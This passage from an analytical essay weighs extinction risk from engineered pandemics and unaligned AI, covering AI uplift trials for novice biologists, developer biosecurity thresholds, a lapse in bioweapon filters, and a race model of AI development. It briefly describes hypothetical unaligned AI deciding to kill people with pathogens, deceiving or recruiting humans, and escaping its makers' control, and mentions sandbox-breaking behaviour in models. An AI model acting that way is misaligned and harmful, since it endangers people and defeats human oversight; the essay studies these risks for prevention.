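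Other sceptics argue that several conditions would all have to hold for a pathogen to kill everyone. First, a pathogen deadly enough must be biologically possible. Even the worst outbreaks of Ebola, which have killed about 90 percent of patients, fall far short of what extinction would take. Somebody must then be able to make the pathogen and want to use it. A secret group could not test whether its weapon worked on a global scale without attracting attention, and a government would have trouble using one as a deterrent, since proving that it had the disease would help its enemies prepare a vaccine. Finally, every country's defences must fail, since humanity would survive if even one country kept the disease out. Far more scientists work on curing diseases than on causing them, so medicine should have advanced by the time anyone can design such a pathogen.

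### What people in biosecurity reply

Many people who work on biosecurity concede that causing human extinction with a pandemic would be extremely hard today, but they object to assuming that this will hold for the rest of the century. The limits that evolution has set on pathogens are not the same as the limits set by physics. Pathogens that could kill everyone may be very rare among all possible organisms, but the ability to search for them is likely to improve enormously, perhaps with help from AI. Similarly, a lack of evidence that amateurs were dangerous in 2023 reveals little about what they will be able to do in 2085.

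A reader of Thorstad's essay objected to his use of Covid-19. Humanity would of course survive 10,000 repeats of a disease that kills a small share of those it infects, the reader argued, so Thorstad should have imagined 10,000 different natural pandemics and asked how many would kill more than half of the people they infected, or more than 90 percent. This is a better question, but it still leaves Ord without an argument for his number. Anyone who claims that civilisation would never recover from a disease that kills half of those it infects must explain why, given that the survivors of the Black Death recovered.

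The strongest reply to the sceptics concerns motives. The Soviet Union prepared many tons of smallpox and plague to kill large numbers of civilians, although the sceptics argue that no sensible government would want a weapon that spreads uncontrollably and might kill its own citizens. Whether or not the Soviet programme made strategic sense, it shows that we cannot rely on governments to reject a weapon because building it would be irrational, though this does not make a weapon of extinction likely.

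The chain of conditions also looks weaker on closer inspection because, much like those in the sceptic's chain about AI, the conditions are not independent. A state with the skill to make an exceptionally dangerous pathogen would also be better at hiding the work and anticipating the response. The argument that medicine will keep up assumes there will be enough time to develop and deploy defences. Even vaccines produced as quickly as those for Covid-19 might come too late, since an unchecked epidemic with an R0 of 3 can infect most of the world in less than a year. The argument that at least one country would keep the disease out is much harder to answer. It relies on isolation rather than medicine, and only something like a mirror bacterium, which doesn't need travellers to carry it, would clearly defeat it.

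The public debate lacks a detailed account of how extinction could happen, partly by design. Researchers who believe they know of a plausible route have the same reason to keep quiet as the forecasting tournament had for holding no open debate on pathogens. Thorstad complains that he has had a hard time getting effective altruists to tell him directly what the threat is supposed to be. His complaint and their silence are both reasonable, but the silence leaves outsiders unable to tell whether the secret argument is strong, weak or nonexistent. Outsiders can allow for specialists knowing more than they publish, but accepting a figure as high as 1 in 30 on that basis takes a great deal of trust, especially when other specialists with access to much of the same knowledge think it is far too high.

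## Where the two routes meet

Ord's table lists unaligned AI and engineered pandemics separately, but some possible extinctions would involve both. AI could affect the danger from pathogens in three ways. A person might use an AI system to help make a pathogen. An unaligned AI might use a pathogen as a weapon, as in RAND's scenario of a system that spreads several diseases at once. Progress in AI might also reduce the danger from pathogens by strengthening defences against disease.

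The first case is misuse, and the deaths would normally count as deaths from an engineered pathogen. The second is harder to classify. The AI system decides to kill people and uses a disease to do it, so an AI specialist and a biologist could each count the case under their own field.

### Counting the same extinction twice

In an example with invented numbers, an unaligned AI or an engineered pathogen kills everyone in 180 of 10,000 equally likely versions of the coming century.

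| How extinction happens | Versions of the century |
|---|---|
| Unaligned AI, by means other than disease | 80 |
| Unaligned AI, using a pathogen | 40 |
| People, using a pathogen they could make only with AI's help | 30 |
| People, using a pathogen they made without that help | 30 |

An AI specialist who counts every extinction caused by an unaligned AI gets 120, or 1.2 percent. A biologist who counts every extinction from an engineered pathogen gets 100, or 1 percent. Adding their answers gives 2.2 percent, but the true total is 1.8 percent, because both of them counted the 40 versions in the second row. The correct sum subtracts the overlap once:

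P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B)

Which route ranks first depends on how the overlapping cases are classified, though the total is always 180. If they are classified by who or what decided to kill, AI leads by 120 to 60. If they are classified by cause of death, pathogens lead by 100 to 80. If AI is blamed for every extinction that could not have happened without it, AI leads by 150 to 30.

Real estimates have the same ambiguity. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, the AI specialists gave a 3 percent chance of extinction from AI by 2100, and the biologists gave a 1 percent chance of extinction from engineered pathogens by then. The combined risk is about 4 percent if the biologists were thinking only of pathogens released by people, but 3 percent if they were thinking only of pathogens released by an AI system. The overlap can change the total by a quarter at most, but it could mean that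 pathogens are no longer the second-largest risk.

Benefits can overlap too. Suppose one programme halves the risk from every route that involves an unaligned AI, which saves 60 of the 180 versions, and another halves the risk from every route that involves a pathogen, which saves 50. If they work independently, the two together save 100 rather than 110, because either programme alone would have saved 10 of them. This may still overstate the second programme's benefit, because an unaligned AI that cannot get a pathogen might turn to a different method, whereas a terrorist may have no other way to threaten the species.

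### How much AI helps a novice

Uplift is the extra ability to do harm that an AI system gives a person, beyond what their existing tools allow. Computer-based tests suggest it is large. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices eight sets of biology problems relevant to biosecurity. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95 percent confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). Experts without AI had also answered four of the sets, and novices with AI beat them on three. The AI systems often did better alone than when novices used them.

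Making a pathogen also takes laboratory work, where the results look very different. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind. The researchers randomly assigned 153 people with almost no laboratory experience to two groups. One group had the internet, and the other also had the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous biology. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone on five tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence. The staff who judged the results did not know who had used AI.

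The trial's main outcome was completion of the three central tasks, which four of the 77 participants with AI (5.2 percent) and five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent) achieved. The ratio of the two success rates is 0.79, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. If the true success rate without AI is 6.6 percent, the result is compatible with AI lowering it to under 2 percent or raising it to about 17 percent. Hong and colleagues had planned for rates of 19 percent without AI and 40 percent with it. With so few successes, the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

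Other results from the trial suggest a modest benefit. The group with AI got further at 21 of the 22 stages the researchers tracked. Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks after the trial and estimated that AI makes success at a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. So the trial is decent evidence that the models of mid-2025 did not give novices the skills of a virologist, but it cannot rule out that AI doubled their chances of success.

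The trial is weaker evidence about the models of late 2026. Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, re-examined the participants' notebooks and their conversations with the models. Many people had failed one of the tasks because they began the practical work with a faulty plan, often after bad advice from AI. Only 29 of the 77 had a plan that could have worked, and 12 of those 29 (41 percent) succeeded. Newer models no longer make several of these mistakes, so a repeat of the trial might find more uplift. As of early November 2026, nobody appears to have published one.

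Some biologists think the practical obstacle was never very high. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) warn in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* that people in biosecurity rely too much on the inexperience of would-be attackers. The trial partly supports this. More than half of the novices without AI learned one task that experts had expected to be hard, but 93 percent failed to complete the three central tasks, even with a fully equipped laboratory and all the materials.

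### What forecasters make of it

Before that trial, the Forecasting Research Institute had asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters how AI would change the chance of a human-caused epidemic, accidental or deliberate, that kills more than 100,000 people. The institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports a median expert estimate of 0.3 percent for 2028, rising to 1.5 percent if AI could match a top team of virologists on a written test of troubleshooting experiments. Most participants expected AI to reach that level after 2030, but the institute and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, found that an OpenAI model had done so by April 2025.

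A later survey suggests that the risk is lower than 1.5 percent a year. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, surveyed 77 superforecasters, biosecurity experts and virologists in the second half of 2025, after AI had passed the test. The respondents' median estimate for 2028 was again 0.3 percent, even though their definition also included outbreaks that kill fewer people but do a trillion dollars of damage. The panels were different, so the comparison is rough. The first panel may have assumed that an AI able to pass the test would also be useful in a laboratory, which turned out not to follow.

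The 77 forecasters also predicted the result of the laboratory trial, and most overestimated how much AI would help. Their median guess was that 27 percent of the novices with AI would complete the central tasks, but only 5.2 percent did. The virologists were furthest off, at 40 percent. After the forecasters learned the result, their median estimate of the yearly risk fell to 0.2 percent. They said they would raise it to 0.7 percent if a later trial found that AI made success five times as likely. They expected the risk to rise by a smaller factor than the success rate, presumably because skill is only one of the things an attacker lacks.

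Little can be inferred directly about extinction from these forecasts. Covid-19 killed many times more than 100,000 people and came nowhere near ending humanity. Help for novices raises the chance that an outbreak gets past prevention, one of the three layers of defence. But the extra outbreaks would mostly involve pathogens that already exist, which are very unlikely to reach everyone. Five times as many outbreaks would therefore raise the chance of extinction by much less than a factor of five.

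### Known weapons and new ones

A disease that could kill everyone would almost certainly have to be new, so AI adds more to the risk of extinction by helping experts than by helping novices. Anthropic, the developer of Claude, makes this distinction in its safety policy, which sets two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It reaches CB-2 if it could in effect replace the experts whose scarcity limits the development of new weapons.

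In June 2026 Anthropic judged that its model Mythos 5 had reached CB-1 but not CB-2. It called the second verdict "a much less clear judgment than for previous models" and thought that, without safeguards, the model could significantly help attackers with plenty of resources. In September Anthropic reached the same conclusions about Mythos 5.1, again with some uncertainty about the second. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) shows that the company had revised the threshold for new weapons before August, so verdicts from different months may not use quite the same standard.

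A developer that judges its own product has a stake in the result, and outside reviewers have urged Anthropic to let others design new tests and make independent assessments. A co-author of the laboratory trial, writing for METR (2026), points out that it covered only one danger, that a novice learns to do something experts can already do. The best evidence therefore concerns the kind of uplift that matters least for extinction. A trial of whether AI helps a team of experts design something new would be harder to set up, because it would need scarce participants and a way to measure success at work nobody has done before, and the research itself could be dangerous.

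There are signs that skilled people are interested in using AI to make biological weapons. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* (2026) reports that Anthropic blocked scientists whose use of its models could have supported weapons development. Some of the requests appear to have come from state laboratories abroad, according to enikos.gr, a Greek news site relaying the *New York Times*. In the same article, Drew Endy, a synthetic biologist at Stanford, says today's chatbots add relatively little to the danger. He is more concerned about models trained directly on genetic data, which can already design working viruses that do not exist in nature.

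Safeguards reduce this danger only while they are switched on. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that filters on the general version of Anthropic's newest model block most biology research tasks, and that organisations can apply for the less restricted version through a life sciences verification programme. But *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026) describes an eleven-month gap in which contractors exchanged messages with Anthropic's models without the biological filters. Anthropic disclosed the gap itself. Such a gap shows that a developer can believe a safeguard is in place when part of its traffic bypasses it, though not that anyone misused the models.

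### An AI system that wants a pathogen

There is much less evidence for the second case. Homeland Security Newswire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1* finds no public evidence that an AI agent has started a biological weapons project by itself, obtained materials for one or released a pathogen. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 acted only on computers. Making a pathogen takes laboratory work, and NTI reports that laboratory robots are not widespread and that even advanced laboratories usually need a person to help the machines.

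An unaligned AI would therefore have to recruit people, by paying or deceiving them, or wait until robots could replace them. If it recruited people, the second case would look much like the first. Investigators would find a laboratory, a few technicians and an AI system that had advised them, and might not be able to tell who had been using whom. This similarity helps prevention, because whatever stops a human group from obtaining dangerous materials also stops a group unknowingly working for an AI system.

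### Which comes first, the attack or the defence

The third case has led some people to argue for building advanced AI quickly. They say humanity will sooner or later learn how to make a pathogen that kills everyone, and will remain exposed to that risk until it has a superintelligence that shares its goals. Such a system could develop countermeasures that stop any infection from spreading, or shut down dangerous research.

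Dickens (2026), in *AI will make biological extinction risks worse before it makes them better*, replies that this gets the order wrong. He believes that nobody can make such a pathogen today, however skilled or malicious, because the science does not exist yet. If that science would take another hundred years of ordinary research, and AI fits those years into ten, somebody could make the pathogen by 2036, even if every AI system refused to help directly. He doubts that biology can advance in general while its few dangerous parts stay unknown.

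Dickens also sees a dilemma in the later stage. An AI system could eliminate the biological risk only by controlling what every person does with biology, and humans would then no longer control their own future. A shorter period between AI that speeds up research and AI that controls everything lowers the biological risk, but it raises the risk of an AI takeover because it leaves less time to make sure that the AI has the right goals.

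Several readers objected that he assumes AI will speed up research but not the institutions that keep research safe. One gave computer security as a counterexample, because a model that finds weaknesses in software can also repair them if defenders get it first. Another agreed about software but saw no reason to expect the same in biology, where a repair has to reach billions of people. A third said developers could steer AI towards monitoring and defence, not just choose how fast to build it. The United Kingdom has started some of this work by setting up an AI Biosecurity Lab to develop medicines and vaccines and to keep AI from helping anyone build a weapon. The lab has £100 million from the government and promises of up to £200 million from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*.

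Dickens says that the balance between attack and defence is irrelevant to his point, because people gain the ability to make a pathogen they couldn't make before, whatever the defences are. That is true of the ability, but extinction also requires the defences to fail. Whether faster research helps depends on what is delaying the defences, as two hypothetical cases show.

In the first case, the defence requires only research, but twenty years more of it than the attack. At today's pace, humanity is exposed for twenty years. If research goes ten times faster, the gap shrinks to two years, so the case for speed is right. In the second case, scientists discover the defence ten research years before the attack, but factories, clinical trials and new laws then take fifteen years that AI cannot shorten. At today's pace, the defence is discovered in year 90 and ready in year 105, five years after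 the attack becomes possible in year 100. At ten times the pace, the defence is discovered in year 9 and ready in year 24, but the attack becomes possible in year 10, so the gap grows to fourteen years.

The second case seems closer to what is known about pandemics. During Covid-19, making and distributing billions of doses took much longer than developing the first vaccines. AI might also speed up factories and trials, but anyone arguing for rushing has to show that it would speed them up as much as it speeds up research.

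Even if the case for speed is right about defence, the gain from hurrying is small on most estimates. Ord's 1 in 30 for engineered pandemics comes to about a third of a percentage point per decade if the risk is spread evenly, so building a protective AI ten years later would add roughly that much risk. On these two risks alone, the delay would be worth it if the extra time lowered his 10 percent for unaligned AI to below about 9.7 percent. Someone who accepts the superforecasters' far lower figure for pathogens has even less reason to hurry. The argument for speed holds only if the pathogen risk is much higher than Ord's estimate, if it lies mostly in the next few years, or if extra time would hardly make AI safer.

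### Measures that serve both risks

The four groups of extinctions in the invented example also help to sort the measures. Very few measures reach all four.

| Measure | People without AI | People with AI | Unaligned AI using a pathogen | Unaligned AI by other means |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screening orders for synthetic DNA | Helps | Helps | Helps somewhat | No effect |
| Detecting outbreaks and protecting people from infection | Helps | Helps | Helps somewhat | No effect |
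| Filters on what AI systems reveal about biology | No effect | Helps | Little effect | No effect |
| Giving AI systems the goals their makers intend | No effect | Little effect | Helps | Helps |
| Guarding AI models against theft and escape | No effect | Helps | Helps | Helps |

The first two measures work on the pathogen, so they do not depend on who wants to release it. Forecasters expect the first to help a lot when combined with safeguards on AI. In the Forecasting Research Institute's study, experts put the yearly risk of a large epidemic at 1.25 percent if AI enabled half of all non-experts to make a live influenza virus. They lowered it to 0.4 percent, close to their original estimate, if AI companies also prevented users from bypassing their safeguards and the law required DNA suppliers to check customers and orders. Both measures are weaker against an unaligned AI, since it might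 look for suppliers that don't check, or try something other than disease.

Filters are meant to stop users from misusing an AI system. They do little against a system that has its own reasons to make a pathogen and can run a copy of itself without the filters. Solving the problem of unaligned AI would still leave much of the danger from misuse in place, because a system that does exactly what its user wants would help a murderer unless its makers also intended it to refuse.

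Guarding the models covers three of the four groups because a thief who copies a model can remove its filters, and a system that escapes its makers' control is no longer subject to their other safeguards. Slowing AI development might hinder even people who work without AI, if Dickens is right that faster science brings dangerous knowledge within everyone's reach sooner. It would also delay whatever AI can contribute to vaccines and early warning, so how much it helps against pathogens depends on the same open question of whether attack or defence will advance faster.

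## How conflict and coordination failure relate to both risks

Someone could accept that AI and pathogens are the most likely routes to human extinction and still think that conflict and failed coordination are the underlying causes. People rush to build dangerous AI because they fear that a rival will build it first, and states develop germ weapons because they have enemies. On this view, anyone who wants to prevent extinction should work on preventing war and improving coordination. Other writers expect work against extinction to make the world more peaceful because it obliges states to cooperate. Both could be right, but a donor who thinks war is the root of the danger would fund diplomacy, while one who expects safety work to bring peace would fund vaccines and AI research.

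### War between great powers

A war between great powers would raise both risks. Governments that feared defeat would have more reason to develop biological weapons, as the Soviet Union did during the Cold War, and to put AI systems in charge of weapons without testing those systems properly. They would probably stop sharing data about outbreaks, and the winner might impose a regime that nobody could later remove. Earlier conflicts also had lasting effects. The Cold War, for example, sped up rocket development and left the world with thousands of nuclear warheads.

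In *The Precipice*, Ord guesses that about a tenth of the coming century's existential risk would disappear if people could be sure that the great powers would not fight each other. Since he puts the total risk at one in six, this comes to about 1.7 percentage points, half his figure for engineered pandemics and 17 times his figure for nuclear war. 80,000 Hours' *Great power conflict* puts the chance that a war directly causes an existential catastrophe in the next century at between 0.05 and 2 percent. Ord's guess covers more because it includes every other danger that war would make worse.

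On these guesses, war is an important risk factor but does not underlie all of the risk. On Ord's figures, halving the risk from unaligned AI would remove 5 percentage points, about three times as much as ruling out great-power war for a century. A risk factor can also be defined so broadly that nearly all of the risk can be attributed to it. "People do not take extinction seriously enough" is an example, but anyone trying to address it would still have to decide which dangers people should take seriously.

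### Weak institutions and accumulating damage

States can also fail to cooperate in peacetime. Liu, Lauta and Maas (2018), in *Governing Boring Apocalypses*, argue that research on extinction concentrates too much on spectacular dangers and too little on the weaknesses that would let a danger succeed. They adapt a formula from the study of disasters:

Existential risk = hazard × vulnerability × exposure

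The hazard is the outside danger, such as an earthquake. Vulnerability is whatever makes a society likely to collapse, such as badly built houses. Exposure is where hazard and vulnerability meet, such as a town on a fault line. Nobody has measured these quantities for extinction, so the formula works as a checklist.

Some vulnerabilities exist because nobody has acted. For example, the world lacks effective global institutions for identifying and dealing with extinction risks. In other cases the institutions exist, but narrow bureaucratic interests or bad incentives keep them from dealing with well-known dangers. Public distrust of the authorities can ruin the response to a disaster even when the plan is good. Ord similarly thinks Covid-19 exposed weaknesses in global institutions.

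Governments maintain other vulnerabilities on purpose. The United States keeps missiles ready to launch on warning of an attack to strengthen deterrence, even though the warning systems can fail. Liu and colleagues quote the theorist Kenneth Boulding's observation that nuclear weapons with no chance of going off would not deter anybody. Fixing the warning systems would not change that reasoning.

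They also fear that simple technical solutions could create a moral hazard, because politicians who can point to more money for vaccine production may treat the problem as solved and neglect harder reforms. The terms "hazards", "vulnerabilities" and "exposures" have since spread beyond academic work. According to *What could go wrong?*, an essay on ways of listing possible crises, the United Nations' disaster-risk office used them in a 2023 report on hazards that could escalate into global or existential catastrophes.

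In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp count the paper by Liu and colleagues among the few alternatives to the field's usual approach. Liu's paper had 24 citations by May 2021, compared with 1,046 for the two papers in which Bostrom defined existential risk. Funding also tended to go to particular dangers. By December 2021, Open Philanthropy had given $196 million to work on potential risks from AI, not all of them existential, and $99 million to biosecurity and pandemic preparedness, compared with $37 million to projects on global catastrophic risks.

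Cremer and Kemp call the field's categories of risk arbitrary and some of its proposed remedies dangerous. They worry about securitisation, in which leaders present a problem as a threat to survival to excuse measures that people would normally reject. For instance, a government convinced that a rival's AI could end humanity might bomb the rival's data centres and so start a war. In the 2024 reprint of *Democratising Risk*, they add that the dominant approach suits the interests of elites who are contributing to the risk.

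Their objection to Bostrom's definition of existential risk is also practical. Under his typology, a humanity that lived fairly and sustainably for a billion years without major technological progress would have suffered an existential catastrophe, just like one that died in a nuclear war. Anyone who accepts this has a reason to reject the simplest protection against a dangerous technology, which is not to build it. Ranking risks by extinction alone avoids this objection.

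Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, distinguishes a decisive catastrophe, in which a superintelligence abruptly destroys or cripples humanity, from an accumulative one, in which many smaller harms from AI weaken society until a further shock causes it to collapse. In her example, set in 2040, AI-generated propaganda has destroyed public trust, automation has eliminated nearly 40 percent of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the world economy has split into an American and a Chinese bloc. Private laboratories with little expertise are using AI to make deadlier pathogens.

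An AI-driven cyberattack then shuts down power grids on three continents. Markets crash, people riot, and governments are too busy at home to organise a common response. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars. No AI system in the story has to seek power. AI first undermines cooperation, and without it the blackout becomes a collapse. If events could go this way, AI and conflict each make the other worse, so it makes little sense to ask which is the real cause.

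Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without humanity dying out. She replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, so a local failure can quickly spread everywhere, as Covid-19 did. Her reply, like Seth Baum's point about power grids and world trade, explains how damage becomes global but not why the last survivors would die. Her scenario is therefore mainly a route to global catastrophe, and would lead to extinction only if the wars released something worse, such as the pathogens from those laboratories.

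### Why a remedy need not address the cause

The usual reply is that a measure can work whatever caused the danger. An air filter removes a virus from a room whether it came from a state, a terrorist or an animal. The formula that Liu and colleagues use supports this reply, because it multiplies its factors together, so removing the hazard reduces the risk to zero however vulnerable society remains. They concede that direct technical solutions may be indispensable for some risks, and that reducing vulnerability would do little against an extreme hazard, such as a physics experiment that made this part of space uninhabitable.

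Attributing extinction risk to coordination failure can also be uninformative. Nearly everyone would prefer to live, so almost any extinction caused by people would be a coordination failure in a loose sense. Many routes to extinction do not fit the strict definition, under which everyone acts reasonably and everyone loses. A terrorist who wants everyone dead does not lose if he succeeds, and a developer who has no idea that a system is dangerous could make the same mistake without any rivals. But companies that know the danger and still hurry because the others are hurrying fit the strict definition exactly.

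One more person might also achieve more through targeted measures than through general diplomacy, even if war contributes a large share of the total risk. 80,000 Hours estimates that thousands of people in governments, universities and think tanks already work on war, and considers great-power war very hard to make less likely. It sees more promise in neglected approaches, especially training experts who understand both international conflict and another major danger, such as advanced AI.

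However, this reply works best for measures like the air filter, which protect whoever installs them. Many targeted measures work only if other countries adopt them too. If one country's suppliers of synthetic DNA check their customers and another's do not, a terrorist can order from abroad. Kasirzadeh proposes central oversight of advanced AI, modelled on the control of nuclear weapons, alongside a network of bodies that monitor separate sectors and share what they find. Much of the monitoring could start within one country, but the central oversight needs governments to agree, which they are unlikely to do on the edge of war. The critics are therefore right that plans for measures that depend on other countries have to account for conflict.

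### How a race reduces safety

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, describe a mathematical model of how rivalry makes AI more dangerous. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI, and only the winner's system matters. The model has five quantities:

- n, the number of teams
- c, a team's capability, a random number between 0 and µ
- µ, the importance of capability compared with risk-taking
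- s, the level of safety that a team chooses, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety)
- e, the enmity between teams, from 0 (a team does not mind who wins) to 1 (a rival's success is as bad as a disaster)

Each team's score is its capability, c, minus its level of precautions, s, so precautions slow a team down. The team with the highest score wins, and its system succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team values its own success at 1, a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams, and a disaster at 0. Capability ranges from 0 to µ. If µ is 10, dropping every precaution gives a team an advantage of only a tenth of that range. If µ is 0.5, a team with no precautions beats even the most capable team with full precautions.

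Suppose two teams, with µ and e both equal to 1, don't know their own capability or each other's. This is plausible, because a team may know its staff and budget but not how hard the problem is. Suppose also that both teams begin with a safety level of 80 percent. If one of them lowers its level by a percentage point, its chance of winning rises by about one point. An extra win is worth 0.8 to it, so it gains 0.8 of a point. But it also faces one more point of danger in the half of cases it would have won anyway, so it loses 0.5 of a point. The team therefore benefits from cutting safety, and the other team has the same incentive.

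They stop at 50 percent, where the gain and the cost are equal. Neither team can then do better by changing its level alone, a situation that game theorists call a Nash equilibrium. The general formula for teams without information is

s = µ / (e × n)

with complete safety whenever the result is 1 or more. Two teams therefore have a 50 percent chance of disaster. Five teams would choose a safety level of 20 percent, which gives an 80 percent chance of disaster.

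With other formulas, Armstrong and colleagues cover teams that know only their own capability and teams that know everyone's. For a µ of 1, all the formulas together give these chances of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody's capability known | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
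| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

More enmity and more teams raise the risk in every column. Surprisingly, so does more information about capabilities. When every team knows everyone's capability, the strongest team takes only as many precautions as it can without losing its lead. Its safety level is its lead divided by the enmity, so close races are the most dangerous. With an enmity of 1, for example, a lead of 0.3 allows a safety level of only 30 percent.

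When each team knows only its own capability, weaker teams take more risk. As a result, adding teams can sometimes reduce the danger, which is an exception to the rule that more teams increase it. With a µ of 4 and an enmity of 0.5, the chance of disaster is 4.7 percent with two teams and 4.0 percent with five, because a group of five is more likely to include a team strong enough to win safely.

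In all three cases the most capable team wins, as it would have if every team had taken full precautions. Racing only makes the winner's system more dangerous. In the example with two uninformed teams, each team's expected payoff is 0.25, half of what it would be if both had chosen complete safety. Here coordination failure does cause the danger, and an agreement that both teams kept would remove it.

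Nobody has measured µ or e, so these percentages are not forecasts. Armstrong and colleagues also point out several simplifications. Every team feels the same enmity, teams know capabilities exactly or not at all, and they go straight to the equilibrium instead of competing over time. The model excludes enmity above 1, at which teams would prefer a disaster to a rival's win. It has no regulator, and it treats all safety as a loss of speed, although some safety work makes a system more useful and easier to sell. The teams also never get a warning that might lead them to slow down, as OpenAI did when it delayed its largest training runs after the incident of July 2026.

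A disaster in the model is not necessarily extinction, and the model fits AI much better than pathogens. Armstrong and colleagues intend it for any technology where being first brings a large advantage. States might compete this way over biological weapons, but a terrorist or a careless laboratory can release a pathogen without competing with anyone. Less enmity between states would therefore remove a larger share of the danger from an AI race than of the danger from pathogens.

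### Whether preventing extinction brings peace

In *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive*, Brauner and Grosse-Holz treat humanity's future as a public good. Everyone benefits if humanity survives, including people not yet born, whether or not they helped pay for its protection. Each country therefore has a reason to leave the cost to others. Because a single actor could start most of the disasters they consider, a careful majority can protect itself only by making sure that everyone else is careful too.

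Because of this need for agreement, they expect work against extinction to promote peace. Even efforts focused on one danger can produce what they call "narrow cooperation", such as the agreements against the spread of nuclear weapons. They also expect people in a calmer world to develop AI more safely and make fewer disastrous decisions in general.

Efforts at prevention may not produce the cooperation they need. Failed talks may leave each side more suspicious, and allies may work together on AI safety mainly to stay ahead of a country outside the alliance. If a few people could start the disaster, even a treaty signed by every government would not be enough. Each government would also have to stop small groups on its own territory, which no state can do reliably today.

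Surveillance is the obvious way to improve that ability, but its effects on peace are mixed. Liu and colleagues give the example of advanced AI surveillance that helps governments find someone engineering a pandemic. The same technology could help a dictatorship identify and repress its opponents. It could also reveal where a rival state has hidden its nuclear weapons, and a state that fears losing its weapons in a surprise attack has more reason to use them early in a crisis. The disease monitoring that Brauner and Grosse-Holz expect to reassure governments need not create these dangers, since a laboratory can test sewage for viruses without tracking individuals or weapons.

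Brauner and Grosse-Holz concede that targeted measures affect peace less, and less certainly, than efforts aimed directly at it. One critic of their essay accepts that the side effects make work against extinction look better, but argues that anyone choosing between projects has to ask whether the alternatives would promote coordination even more. For instance, work to prevent extreme suffering in the far future also relies heavily on cooperation. The critic concludes that people who mainly want coordination should promote it directly, unless work against extinction serves their other goals better.

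The choice between measures depends on how much one values reducing each risk. Suppose, hypothetically, that a vaccine programme removes 10 units of extinction risk and 1 unit of war risk, while a diplomatic programme at the same price removes 3 and 5. Someone who values the two kinds of unit equally should choose the vaccines, by 11 to 8. Someone who values a unit of war risk twice as much as a unit of extinction risk should choose diplomacy, by 13 to 12. A good side effect can decide between two similar measures, but it is a poor reason to adopt a measure that does little against extinction. Harmful side effects should be subtracted from a measure's value.

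### Four questions about any measure

These side effects depend more on how a measure works than on whether it concerns AI or pathogens. Four questions help to predict them:

1. Does it need rivals to agree?
2. Does it make them feel more or less threatened?
3. Does it build inspection or contacts that they can use in other disputes?
4. Does it protect those who adopt it alone?

An agreement can bring hostile governments into regular talks, which is the effect Brauner and Grosse-Holz hope for. But it is only as reliable as the relations between its members. A war would probably end it just as both risks were rising, and a plan that relied entirely on the agreement would then offer little protection.

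Rivals also judge a measure by what it enables, because they cannot be sure of the intention behind it. A country that vaccinated its whole population against a rare and deadly virus might be preparing for an epidemic or planning to start one. Sharing the vaccine would make the peaceful explanation more believable. Similarly, a joint AI project can reduce hostility among its members but increase it towards everyone left out.

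Inspectors, emergency lines and regular meetings between scientists can remain useful after the dispute that led to them has ended. The Biological Weapons Convention, which bans germ weapons, created no inspectorate, so it offers less to build on than a treaty with one. Inspecting AI developers could do harm, because in the race model teams that learn how close they are to each other may cut their precautions. Yet Armstrong and colleagues warn that secrecy makes trust and agreement harder. Inspectors could avoid much of this problem by checking a team's precautions without revealing its capabilities. If the checks let every team hold the others to a high level of safety, knowing who is ahead does much less harm.

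Measures that protect a country whatever its neighbours do, such as a stock of protective masks, can survive a war, but for the same reason they give rivals little cause to talk. The benefit of caution in a race, by contrast, depends on what other teams do. Suppose that one of the two uninformed teams, with µ and e at 1, raises its safety level from 50 to 100 percent and the other stays at 50. The careful team now wins only if its capability is more than 0.5 ahead, so its chance of winning falls from 50 to 12.5 percent. The other team wins the remaining 87.5 percent of the time, with an even chance of disaster when it does. The total risk therefore falls only from 50 to about 44 percent, whereas it would fall to zero if both teams made the change.

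## Measures against pathogens, and their effect on conflict

Some protection against pathogens works for whoever buys it, whereas a careful team in an AI race gains little unless its rivals are careful too. A respirator works equally well in Oslo whether or not anyone in Moscow owns one. Other measures against pathogens need everyone to comply. For example, a ban on certain experiments fails if one capable laboratory ignores it and publishes the results.

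Two plans between them cover most of the options. In *Delay, Detect, Defend* (2022), the biologist Kevin Esvelt proposes keeping dangerous knowledge and materials out of reach while governments build defences. In *The four pillars* (2025), Andrew Snyder-Beattie, who headed biosecurity funding at Open Philanthropy, proposes four ways to keep a society running if prevention fails: protective equipment, protected buildings, early detection, and drugs and vaccines developed after an attack. He thinks the first three could be widely available by the end of 2027 for less than $1 billion.

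### Limits on dangerous research

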